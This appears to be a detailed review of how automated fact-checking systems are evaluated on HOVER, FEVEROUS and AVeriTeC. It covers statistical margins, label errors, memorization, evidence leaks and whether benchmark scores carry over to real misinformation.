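Two open-book scores can also come from different text collections. The official HOVER collection has only the introductions of Wikipedia articles as of October 2017, while the FEVEROUS collection has full articles as of December 2020. Wang and Shu instead used Google limited to Wikipedia, which they describe as equivalent to ProgramFC's open-book setting, but Google searches full, current articles and ranks them using far more than word matching.

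When Wang and Shu let FOLK search the whole web, its HOVER scores fell by 3.7 to 5.7 points. With about 100 claims at each of the three depths, that is four to six claims per depth. Scores fell at every depth, so the evidence source probably matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The age of the official collections is another problem. The prompts of both ProgramFC and FOLK include the claim that Thomas Friedman has won more Pulitzer Prizes than Colson Whitehead. In October 2017, Friedman had three and Whitehead had one. Whitehead won a second in 2020, and a third would make the claim false, but its HOVER label would not change. A system that searches today's web, or relies on a model trained on recent text, can therefore lose points for knowing about events after the dataset was made. A system that searches the old collection avoids this, but its score is a poor measure of how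 well it handles current information.

### Several tests under the name FEVEROUS

Researchers have tested systems on the full FEVEROUS development set of 7,890 claims, on FEVEROUS-S and on other selections. *Trification* refers to FEVEROUS-S as FEVEROUS. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* starts from 7,389 claims, which is the number of supported and refuted claims in the development set, and samples 4,000 with balanced labels. This sample keeps the tables but drops the third label. Wang and Shu drew separate samples for numerical claims, multi-hop claims and claims that combine text and tables.

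The choice of labels alone can change a score a lot. The best verifier that Aly and colleagues tested with gold evidence had a macro-F1 of 70 over three labels, but its average for supported and refuted claims alone was 88. Comparing the 70 with DeBERTaV3-NLI's 92 on FEVEROUS-S would therefore give the false impression that DeBERTaV3-NLI was far better at telling true claims from false ones.

### How large a lead has to be

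Every test uses a limited number of claims, and another sample of similar claims would give a somewhat different score. If a system judges a share p of n claims correctly, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a system with an accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Claims tested | Example | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One of FOLK's samples | ±9.6 |
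| 1,039 | HOVER, 4-hop | ±3.0 |
| 1,126 | HOVER, 2-hop | ±2.9 |
| 1,835 | HOVER, 3-hop | ±2.2 |
| 2,962 | FEVEROUS-S | ±1.8 |

Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate leads Bootstrapping, the next-best method on 4-hop claims, by 1.7 points. This is smaller than the margin for either score, but that is not the right test of a lead. Both systems judged the same claims, so a hard claim tends to lower both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Only the claims that exactly one system judges correctly affect the comparison. If D is the number of such claims, the margin for the difference in accuracy is roughly:

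margin = 1.96 × √D / n

The 1.7-point lead on the 1,039 4-hop claims, about 18 claims, could easily be chance. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 20% of the claims (D = 208), the margin is 2.7 points. At 10%, it is 1.9 points. The lead would exceed the margin only if D were below about 83, or 8% of the claims. If two systems were each 60% accurate and their errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on 48% of the claims. These two share a backbone model, so their errors probably overlap, but enough overlap to bring the figure below 8% seems unlikely.

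The other leads over the next-best method are less likely to be due to sampling error, though the 2.0-point lead over BiDeV on 3-hop claims is borderline. The 3.9-point lead on FEVEROUS-S is about 117 of 2,962 claims, which is more than sampling error would normally produce, even if the two systems made their errors on entirely different claims.

These calculations treat macro-F1 as if it were accuracy, which is reasonable for a rough check on HOVER because its labels are nearly balanced. But macro-F1 also depends on how a system's errors are distributed between the labels. A better method is the paired bootstrap, which draws 1,039 claims at random from the 1,039 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates both systems' macro-F1 scores and the difference between them. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin. This method requires each system's verdict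 on every claim, which a table of final scores does not contain.

Liu and colleagues report significant improvements for BiDeV, based on ten rounds of bootstrap sampling. If they counted the rounds in which BiDeV's lead disappeared, ten rounds are too few, because the smallest nonzero share is one in ten and the usual significance threshold is one in 20. If they instead ran a standard test on the ten scores, adding more rounds would make almost any difference look significant, because each round reuses the same claims.

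A bootstrap that treated every HOVER claim as independent would understate the uncertainty in a system's score. Annotators often derived several claims from the same original question, and a system that misunderstands one may misunderstand the others. Resampling whole groups of related claims would address this, but the resulting error estimate would still leave out the variation between runs of a model that chooses its words partly at random.

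### Settings chosen on the test claims

Nearly all teams report results on the development sets. If they also tune their settings on those sets, their scores will partly reflect how well the settings fit those particular claims.

Gong and colleagues give unusually clear figures on how much a setting can matter. Their system, EACon, summarizes the evidence around keywords from the claim, splits the claim into parts and checks each part. The prompt for checking a part can include the original claim or leave it out. These are the results with Vicuna:

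| Prompt for each part | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the original claim | 68.55 | 66.43 | 63.42 | 82.53 |
| Without it | 68.37 | 62.57 | 55.70 | 89.37 |
| Plain prompt, no EACon | 64.08 | 64.63 | 59.59 | 81.69 |

Gong and colleagues' main results use the first version for HOVER and the second for FEVEROUS-S, so EACon beats the plain prompt everywhere. With the first version throughout, its gain on FEVEROUS-S would fall from 7.7 points to 0.8. With the second throughout, it would do worse than the plain prompt on 3-hop and 4-hop claims. They sensibly justify the choice by saying that a part of a complicated claim is hard to understand on its own. But they compared the versions on the same claims they used for the main results, and a user with new claims would not know in advance which version to use.

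Sun and colleagues also use different settings for the two benchmarks, including the number of documents and the confidence below which the model reconsiders its verdict. They report that these values worked best but do not describe a separate set of claims for choosing them. Their choice of settings may have contributed to their clearest lead, on FEVEROUS-S. A team could instead choose settings using HOVER's 18,171 training claims.

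### Errors in the labels

A system can also lose points because the label is wrong. Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks for *Verifying the Verifiers*:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example. At least one disagreed with the label in about 40% of cases.
2. Language models acting as judges then checked whether the reasoning behind these verdicts was complete, logically coherent and faithful. This left 344 examples.
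3. Five of the researchers examined the 344, with two people on each example, at about four minutes apiece.

They found that 117 examples, or 6.7% of the total, had the wrong label and that 159, or 9.1%, were ambiguous. The model was wrong on the other 68. Of the 300 HOVER claims in the sample, 19 were ambiguous. The two people agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at first, so bad labels were hard to identify.

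Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine verifiers again, without solved examples in the prompts. The top five changed as follows:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
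| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck scored 0.7 points above o1 with the original labels but 4.2 points below it with the revised labels. A researcher using the original labels could have concluded that a small trained verifier was as good as o1. MiniCheck's exact new rank is less meaningful, because it is only half a point behind the Llama model.

Random labeling errors would not cause such a reversal. If a fraction e of the labels on a two-label test is wrong at random, the accuracy gap between two systems shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a 3.0-point lead would appear as 2.6 points. The order changes only when the systems differ in how they judge the faulty examples, as MiniCheck and the larger models did.

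The audit's design may have exaggerated that difference. People inspected only examples where at least one of the four models disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards a verdict one of those models had given. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the new ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same developer as o3-mini and may make similar judgments. The selection could also explain why o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, far below what guessing would score. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label borderline cases differently, which may also be true.

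They warn against applying their combined rate of about 16% to the original benchmarks. Before the audit, a language model had removed about 42% of the collected examples because they seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify, which would lower the rate. The team had also balanced the labels and did not inspect every example. The share of bad labels in all of HOVER could therefore be higher or lower. Even a low rate matters when the lead is small. If only 2% of the 4-hop claims were ambiguous, that would be about 21 claims, more than the 18 that separate the two best methods in the 2026 table.

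### Correct verdicts without the evidence

Some claims contain clues to their labels. These clues let a BERT model that Jiang and colleagues tested without evidence reach 63.7% on HOVER. On FEVEROUS, a model given only the claim reached 58%, barely above the 56% from always choosing the most common label. Aly and colleagues compare this with the older FEVER dataset, where a claim-only model reached about 62%, against 33% for the most common label. Models can gain much less from the claim alone on FEVEROUS than on HOVER or FEVER.

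HOVER's training labels also depend on the number of hops, with short claims supported more often than long ones. A rule that accepts every 2-hop and 3-hop claim and rejects every 4-hop claim would be right on 63.5% of the training set but only 50.4% of the development set. The imbalance therefore cannot explain the model's 63.7% accuracy, which must come from the wording of the claims. It may even have hurt the model on 2-hop claims, where its accuracy was lowest, at 57.5%, by teaching it to accept too many of them.

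These clues make it hard to compare trained and prompted systems, because a verifier trained on all of HOVER can learn them, while a model prompted with 20 examples mostly cannot.

A system can also learn a shortcut from the way researchers present missing evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) tests two ways of creating "not enough information" examples on HOVER. One puts a placeholder where the evidence should be, and the other leaves out the evidence for one hop. A model trained on placeholders had an F1 for the "not enough information" label of 1.00 on placeholder examples but 0.00 on examples with a missing hop. A model trained on missing hops scored 0.84 on missing hops and 0.97 on placeholders.

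The first model had evidently learned to recognize the placeholder instead of checking whether the evidence was sufficient. No person confirmed that removing a hop left the evidence insufficient. For example, the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* could still be refuted without the article on Cameron. But such cases can't explain a score of zero, and the result shows that perfect scores on one kind of incomplete evidence may not carry over to another.

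### Memorized facts and memorized claims

A model's score with evidence doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because the model can reach the right verdict mostly by remembering facts from Wikipedia. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* reports an extreme case, in which Qwen3-32B labeled 64% of HOVER claims correctly without evidence and 65% with it.

It would be a more serious problem if the models had memorized the test claims and their labels. Both development sets have been public for years. The same study points out that every instruction-tuned model came out after the two datasets, so researchers have no similar earlier models for comparison. It adds that such leakage is generally hard to measure, and it does not try to measure it.

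The closed-book scores set a rough upper limit on how much the five open models in that study had memorized. A model that had memorized every label would score close to 100 without evidence, but these models had a macro-F1 of 53 to 59 on HOVER. If they guessed whenever they did not remember, they remembered the labels or the underlying facts for no more than about a fifth of the claims. The limit is approximate because a model might recall a claim's label under one prompt and not under another, and it does not apply to larger models such as o1.

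It remains untested whether the leading models have memorized HOVER and FEVEROUS claims. The January 2026 experiment with reversed claims comes closest to a test on stronger models, but its claims were chosen because they had perfect results, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. Researchers could give a model the first half of a claim and see whether it produces the rest word for word, or compare its scores on the original claims with its scores on new claims about the same facts.

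### Controls for a fair comparison

The most useful addition to a table like the one from January 2026 would also be among the cheapest: a plain prompt with solved examples, run on the same backbone model and with the same passages as the new method. A full comparison would need several other controls:

- **Models.** Run every prompted method on at least two backbones, including a current one, and include a verifier trained on the whole training set.
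- **Evidence.** Use one text collection with a stated date, give each method the same limit on passages and model calls, and report gold-evidence and open-book scores separately.
- **Claims.** State the number of claims, the labels, and whether FEVEROUS includes tables.
- **Settings.** Choose prompts, thresholds and the number of documents on training claims, then use the development set once. A final run on HOVER's private test labels would be better still.
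- **Uncertainty.** Repeat each run, publish the verdict on every claim, and use a paired bootstrap that keeps related claims together.
- **Shortcuts and memory.** Report how each trained verifier does with the claim alone and how each language model does without evidence, on the same claims as the main test.
- **Labels.** Have people check a random sample of the claims, including those on which all the systems agree with the label, and report scores with and without the ambiguous ones.
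- **New claims.** Add a set written from articles that appeared after the models' training data ends, so that neither the claims nor the facts could have been memorized.

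## Do the results carry over to real misinformation?

There is a good case that results on HOVER and FEVEROUS carry over to real misinformation, even though annotators wrote the claims to test software, not to deceive the public. Anyone who checks a politician's figures or a rumor about a vaccine also has to find linked facts, combine them and show the evidence. A system that can't do this with Wikipedia, where the articles are tidy and mostly reliable, is unlikely to manage it on the open web.

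### Real claims also take several steps

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had already checked. Annotators reworded each claim so that it made sense on its own, split the check into questions, answered them from web pages that predated the claim, and gave a verdict. Another annotator then chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, the claim went through a second round, and the team dropped it if the verdicts still differed. Agreement on the verdicts (kappa) was 0.62, about the same as for HOVER and FEVEROUS.

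These claims need about 2.6 questions each on average, and their own wording is often a poor search query. In a small test on 20 claims, reported in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six claims, searching with model-written questions found it for nine, and searching with the annotators' questions found it for 16. HOVER has the same difficulty by design, because names in its claims were replaced with descriptions.

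Evidence also gets harder to find as a real claim needs more of it. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open competition on AVeriTeC in which the average evidence score was 0.31 for claims with one annotated question and answer, 0.26 for claims with two and 0.20 for claims with three or more. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which penalizes systems that submit too few answers. But the score of the team HUMANE, which submitted ten answers per claim, also fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Three teams reported that it helped to search in several rounds, each building on the last, as it did for Baleen on HOVER.

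### False claims that nobody has answered yet

The annotators of HOVER and FEVEROUS started from Wikipedia text, so the facts needed to judge a claim are nearly always in Wikipedia. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argues that this is the biggest difference between the benchmarks and real fact-checking. Its example is a false rumor that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would spare the sharks until the rumor had spread. A search for a direct contradiction therefore finds nothing.

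Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption, that COVID-19 vaccines use squalene harvested from sharks. This kind of refutation works only if the checker knows that the claim rests on the assumption, a condition Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee. Another claim in their paper describes a protest in the Netherlands as opposing COVID-19 measures, when it was about gas extraction. A news report on gas protests refutes this claim only if both concern the same event.

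To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles on 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 claims, such as those involving scam pages or doctored images, and recorded the main way fact-checkers had refuted each of the other 75.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disproved the reasoning behind it | 35 | 47% |
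| Found evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 | 27% |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| Relied on experts | 1 | 1% |

Only the 20 claims in the second row fit the HOVER and FEVEROUS task. Glockner and colleagues describe a circular problem with the 49 claims that were refuted through their reasoning or source. A system that searches only for the content of the claim cannot tell that a text about squalene is relevant, because it would first have to know why the claim is wrong.

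The exact shares are uncertain because the sample is small and comes from two English-language sites, and because choosing one main strategy per claim takes judgement. The argument also applies more strongly to the task than to language models themselves. Someone who traces the shark claim to squalene and then looks up the vaccines' ingredients is doing multi-hop reasoning, and an agent given the speaker, date and place of a claim could attempt the same. HOVER and FEVEROUS give a system only the sentence, so they cannot measure whether it can find a claim's origin.

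### Search results that contain the answer

Tests on real claims face the opposite problem once a fact-checking article exists, because a search may return the verdict itself. Glockner and colleagues measured these leaks in MultiFC, a large set of real claims paired with Google results. Of its 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one result that seemed to come from a fact-check or repeat its conclusion. The researchers then read the results for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them. Only five had refuting evidence and no leak.

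Systems use these leaks. A BERT model trained on PolitiFact claims predicted the right label for 59% of test claims with leaked evidence and 26% of those without. The two groups have different mixes of labels, but the researchers confirmed the effect by giving the model leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

For 40 of the 100 claims, the search returned text that supported the false claim, and in 35 of these cases that text was also misinformation. Wikipedia benchmarks hardly test this problem. A verifier trained on HOVER learns to treat every passage as true, but on the open web it would also have to judge which passages are reliable.

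Leaked verdicts are useful in practice when a false claim is repeated, because a system can match the new post with the old fact-check. Glockner and colleagues recommend using existing articles this way. But a high score on leaked evidence does not show how well a system handles a claim that nobody has checked.

### Questions that the claim leaves unstated

A HOVER claim states explicitly what needs checking. The claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* names the film, the relation and the country, so a model can turn it into steps almost phrase by phrase. In "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", the steps are not stated. A checker has to realize that the claim depends on when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and then compare the dates. ProgramFC struggled with such claims, so Pan and colleagues concluded that it was not ready for real-world claims.

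The Aristotle example is probably easy for current models, since it needs only common knowledge. Political claims are harder because the unstated question often depends on what listeners will take the claim to mean. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that families earning $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The $794 figure is real, but it is the average for the 8 million households whose taxes would go up, only 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in the lower three-fifths by income. The claim is labelled false because it suggests that such families in general would pay more, but a program that verified only the amount would accept it.

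ClaimDecomp, a 2022 dataset by Jifan Chen and colleagues, addresses this difficulty by pairing 1,250 PolitiFact claims with literal questions, which follow from the claim's wording, and implied questions, which do not. For the tax claim, a literal question would be how large the increase is, and an implied one would be how many families face it. Akhter and colleagues point out that the questions were derived from the journalists' published explanations as well as from the claims. The questions show what a good check should cover, but a system checking a new claim has no such explanation to work from.

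A claim can also contain a hidden assumption. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. The obvious question, which movie won, assumes that there were Oscars in 1928, but the first ceremony was held in 1929. Their system therefore rewrites each question to remove such assumptions. With the model QwQ-32B, splitting claims into questions raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 4.8 points on two datasets of biomedical and Wikipedia claims. Removing assumptions then changed it by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, so most of the benefit came from splitting claims into questions. Neither dataset contains political claims, where hidden assumptions should matter more.

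### True facts that mislead

In 2020, the US politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. AVeriTeC's annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, which supports the claim. They also found that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labeled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers both claims with conflicting evidence and claims that rely on selective evidence.

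Neither HOVER nor FEVEROUS has such a label. A HOVER annotator with only the figures for 2007 and 2017 would have had to call the claim supported. FEVEROUS annotators did consider whether a claim would mislead them, but only to decide when missing information counts as a refutation. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset leaves out the true but decontextualized facts that real misinformation often uses. Better retrieval of gold evidence can't fix this, because a cherry-picked claim already comes with good evidence and the checker has to look for what the speaker left out.

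Systems do very badly on cherry-picked claims and claims with too little evidence. In the 2024 competition, the winner scored 73% on refuted claims, 19% on cherry-picked claims and 12% on claims with too little evidence. In 2025, the winner scored 40%, 6% and 10%. The 2025 figures for the two rarer labels come from only about 17 and 42 claims, but the pattern is the same in both years. One reason is that teams have little to gain from these two labels, which cover about 6% of the 2025 test. Some teams left them out of their systems.

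HOVER merges the label for insufficient evidence with "refuted", but a newspaper has to keep the two separate. A true statement about a town council's vote last week will usually have no support in Wikipedia, so a system trained on HOVER would give it the same verdict as a proven falsehood.

### AVeriTeC scores from 2024 to 2026

The organizers of the AVeriTeC competitions count a verdict only if the system also returns good enough evidence, a rule similar to the joint scores for HOVER and FEVEROUS. Results have differed greatly across three rounds. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent round, which used claims that combine text with images.

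| Round | Test claims | Limits on systems | Evidence needed | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,214, text | None on the model | Word-overlap score of at least 0.25 | 63% | 11% |
| 2025 | 1,000, text | Open models, one GPU, one minute per claim | More than half of the marked facts | 33% | 20% |
| 2026 | 352, text and images | None on the model | At least 30% of the marked evidence | 55% | 11% |

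The organizers changed the claims, the permitted models and the scoring together, so the fall from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that systems got worse. The limit on models was probably not the main cause. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-4o in the winning 2025 system, the score fell from 33% to 27%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, but the larger model did not bring back the 2024 scores.

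The 2024 scores also made systems look better than they were in some respects. The evidence score compared wording and had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same evidence (0.01 for how much of the marked evidence a system had covered). In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the marked evidence by giving different numbers, but scored well because the sentences looked alike. In 2025, a language model compared the evidence fact by fact instead, and the correlation rose to 0.40. The web pages supplied to the teams in 2024 also turned out to include human fact-checks of some of the test claims.

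Scores are much higher when only the verdict counts. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), HerO, the 2024 runner-up, labelled 75.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims correctly, and InFact, the winner, labelled 72.4%. When evidence also counted, InFact scored higher on the test claims, with 63% to HerO's 57%. Without any evidence, GPT-4o labelled 53.2% of the development claims correctly, less than the 61% a system would get by calling every claim refuted. As on HOVER and FEVEROUS, the verdict score alone overstates how well a system can justify its answers.

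These results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The 2024 teams mostly used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the 2025 rules excluded models too large to run on a single GPU with 23 GB of memory. The absolute scores are therefore dated, but the weakness on cherry-picked claims persisted from one round to the next.

### Claims about numbers

Numbers are much more common in political claims than in the benchmarks. V and colleagues found that 36% of the statements worth checking in a collection of US presidential debates involved quantities. Numerical reasoning is the main difficulty in only about a tenth of FEVEROUS claims. Their dataset, QuanTemp, has 15,514 real claims that contain numbers or dates, collected from 45 fact-checking organizations and labelled true, false or conflicting.

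QuanTemp is one of the few works to apply a method from the HOVER literature to real claims. To collect evidence, V and colleagues searched Google for each claim and for questions generated with ProgramFC and ClaimDecomp. They explain that searching for the claim alone gives a narrow set of results that favors claims somebody has already checked. They removed results from more than 150 fact-checking domains to prevent leaks, which left 423,320 snippets. ProgramFC's way of splitting claims was thus useful for finding evidence about real claims, but this use does not test its verdicts.

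The best system tested had a macro-F1 of 58.3. Labelling every test claim false would give 57% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 24, so the best system is well above that baseline, though still far from reliable. Two findings are consistent with the case for trained verifiers. Models trained to handle numbers outperformed general entailment models by up to 11.8%, and small models trained on these claims outperformed prompted GPT-3.5. The second result may no longer hold, because GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

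Numerical claims remained difficult in the AVeriTeC competitions. The 2025 winner scored 17% on them and 40% on claims about events and properties. In 2024 the scores were much closer, at 58% and 64%. Akhtar and colleagues think the new scoring, which compares facts instead of wording, contributed to the wider gap. That is plausible, because a wrong figure barely affects a comparison of wording.

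### The same models on Wikipedia claims and on rumors

Scores from different competitions are hard to compare because the claims, models and scoring all differ. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs in the context of Evidence-based Claim Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three models, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 500 claims with evidence from each of three sources. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. Each model received several prompts, with and without a written explanation.

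Nine annotators had also sorted the claims by the reasoning they require. In deductive cases, the verdict follows directly from the evidence, while in abductive cases the evidence is incomplete and the checker has to choose the most plausible conclusion. One abductive claim is that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence describes only the seasons on Neptune.

| | VitaminC | CLIMATE-FEVER | PHEMEPlus |
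|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | Wikipedia | Online claims about climate | Rumors on Twitter |
| Sentences of evidence, average | 1.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Macro-F1 across models and prompts | 85–90 | 70–87 | 69–76 |
| Errors on deductive claims, average | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Errors on abductive claims, average | 32% | 49% | 45% |

(The paper also gives a macro-F1 of 92 for GPT-4o with one prompt on CLIMATE-FEVER. This can't be right, because the error rates for the same run amount to 62 mistakes in 500 claims, which allows 87 at most.)

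The models' average error rate, weighted by how common each type of reasoning is, rises from about 12% on Wikipedia claims to 22% on rumors. Roughly nine of those ten points come from deductive claims, where the evidence settles the matter but the models still made twice as many mistakes on rumors. The failures at abductive reasoning that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues stress explain little of the gap, because only 36 of the 500 rumors and 29 of the Wikipedia claims are abductive.

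The most likely reason is the amount and kind of text. VitaminC claims come with about one sentence of evidence, whereas the rumors come with seven or eight from news articles. The short evidence makes VitaminC an easier test than HOVER, so the gap between HOVER and real rumors may be smaller than the table suggests. However, these models received the right evidence for every rumor, which would not happen in a deployed system.

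The effect of a prompt also depended on the source of the claims. Asking for an explanation in prompts without solved examples raised macro-F1 by one to four points on the Wikipedia claims and the rumors, but lowered it by five to nine points on the climate claims. A ranking of prompting methods on HOVER may therefore not hold for claims from other sources.

In 2024, the AVeriTeC organizers produced more direct evidence about one of the trained verifiers when they checked whether the teams' answers followed from the web pages cited. They used a DeBERTaV3 model trained on the same five datasets as the DeBERTaV3-NLI that scored 92 on FEVEROUS-S with gold evidence. It labelled about 80% of the answers neutral, meaning that the page neither supported nor contradicted them. The organizers then read 80 answers that the model had not accepted, 20 from each of the top four teams, and judged that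 68 did follow from the page.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this failure to length and unfamiliar text. The pages the winning team cited averaged over 4,000 words, while the passages in ANLI, one of the model's training sets, averaged about 50. The verifier's task was also slightly different here, since it judged answers rather than the claims themselves. Even so, its high score on short, clean passages did not predict how well it would work on ordinary web pages.

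### Choosing what to check

HOVER and FEVEROUS supply claims worth checking. In practice, someone has to select claims from speeches or social media posts, and the share of selected claims that are false affects how far a verdict can be trusted. Suppose a system judges 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims correctly. On a balanced test like HOVER's development set, 80% of its "false" verdicts would be right. Among 1,000 social media posts of which 100 are false, it would label 80 false posts and 180 true posts as false, so only 31% of its "false" verdicts would be right. Among claims selected by fact-checkers, of which perhaps nine in ten are false, the figure would be 97%.

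That last proportion is realistic. Glockner and colleagues looked at 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had checked and found that fewer than 10% of those from 2021 were correct. In AVeriTeC, 72% of the 2025 test claims are also refuted. A system tuned to such claims scores better if it favours "refuted", but it would label too many ordinary posts as refuted.

The text benchmarks also omit images. About 80% of online claims combine text with images or other media, according to research that Cao and colleagues cite. A photograph may be genuine but come from another year or country, so fact-checkers run a reverse image search to find where it appeared earlier. They did so for 67% of the claims in the 2026 test. All six systems in that test beat the baseline, and the winner, HUMANE, gained partly by improving how it collected evidence. It reloaded the supplied web pages with an automated browser,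 because the original download had left many of them empty or captured only menus and cookie notices. HOVER's users don't have to do this because its Wikipedia text is already prepared.

Most research also covers only English. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 65 papers between January 2022 and March 2025 that introduced new datasets, of which 50 covered only English and 52 used only text. QuanTemp started with 278,636 fact-checks, and removing those in other languages cut the collection in half.

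Claims about breaking news have to be checked quickly, but the facts about an attack or a plane crash may take days to become clear. HOVER's evidence is Wikipedia text from 2017, which never changes. Nearly a third of the 399 Twitter rumors that Akhter and colleagues used were labelled unverified. Early in a story, the right answer is often that nobody knows yet, and HOVER's scoring gives no credit for that answer.

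### When people rely on the verdict

Journalists are the most common intended users of these tools. According to Akhtar and colleagues, they often work with few resources and name cost as a major reason for adopting or rejecting a technology. These constraints favor small verifiers and short pipelines over agents that make dozens of calls. In the 2025 competition, the fastest system took seven seconds per claim and scored 20%, while the winner took 54 seconds and scored 33%.

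A journalist also needs to know whether the quoted evidence is faithful to its source. In the 2024 check, 12 answers did not follow from their source pages, mostly because the system had taken a snippet out of context. Eight of the 12 answers came from a single team. Someone who read only the answer would have no reason to doubt it, so the link to the original page is at least as important as the model's summary.

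Systems can also wrongly reject true claims. In 2025, people read the evidence that systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When they judged that the evidence supported the claim, the system had answered "refuted" in 12% of cases (17% in 2024). Glockner and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such errors by wording a false claim so that a system accepts it, or by citing a system's mistake to discredit a true claim.

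An accuracy score treats all these errors alike, and no score on HOVER, FEVEROUS or AVeriTeC measures what people believe after reading a verdict. People who use a tool that is right nine times out of ten might end up better informed, or they might accept its wrong verdicts without checking. Finding out which happens requires an experiment in which people read both right and wrong verdicts.

### Why researchers still write their own claims

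Benchmark builders have a reasonable reply to most of these objections. Zerong and colleagues explain that when annotators write the claims, the builders can control the balance of labels, the complexity of the claims and the kind of reasoning they need. Jiang and colleagues could study how performance changes from two to four hops only because they had made thousands of claims at each depth. Real claims don't come sorted this way, so it's hard to tell why a system failed on them.

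Claims written for a dataset also make evidence easier to score. HOVER's scorer only needs to check whether a system returned a marked sentence from each article. For a real claim, different evidence may be equally good. In an example from Akhtar and colleagues about drinking in South Africa, one piece of evidence might be that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, and another that the average person drank 7.1 litres of alcohol. Either could help establish how the country compares with others, but the two share hardly any words. Even the improved 2025 scoring agrees only moderately with human judges.

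Real claims don't guarantee better labels either. Zerong and colleagues had two annotators judge 50 health claims, with all the marked evidence provided. The annotators agreed with each other on 76% of the claims and with the dataset's labels on also 76%. They disagreed partly because they read phrases such as "only 5 out of 100 benefit" differently. By comparison, people agreed with HOVER's merged labels 90% of the time.

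This reply justifies using HOVER and FEVEROUS to test whether a system can follow a chain of facts or cite the right sentences. It is a much weaker justification for using them to predict performance on real misinformation, because controlling the claims removes the missing evidence, unstated questions and selective facts. To make that prediction, a team could run the same system, with the same model and settings, on HOVER and on recent AVeriTeC claims, and report the verdict and evidence scores for both.
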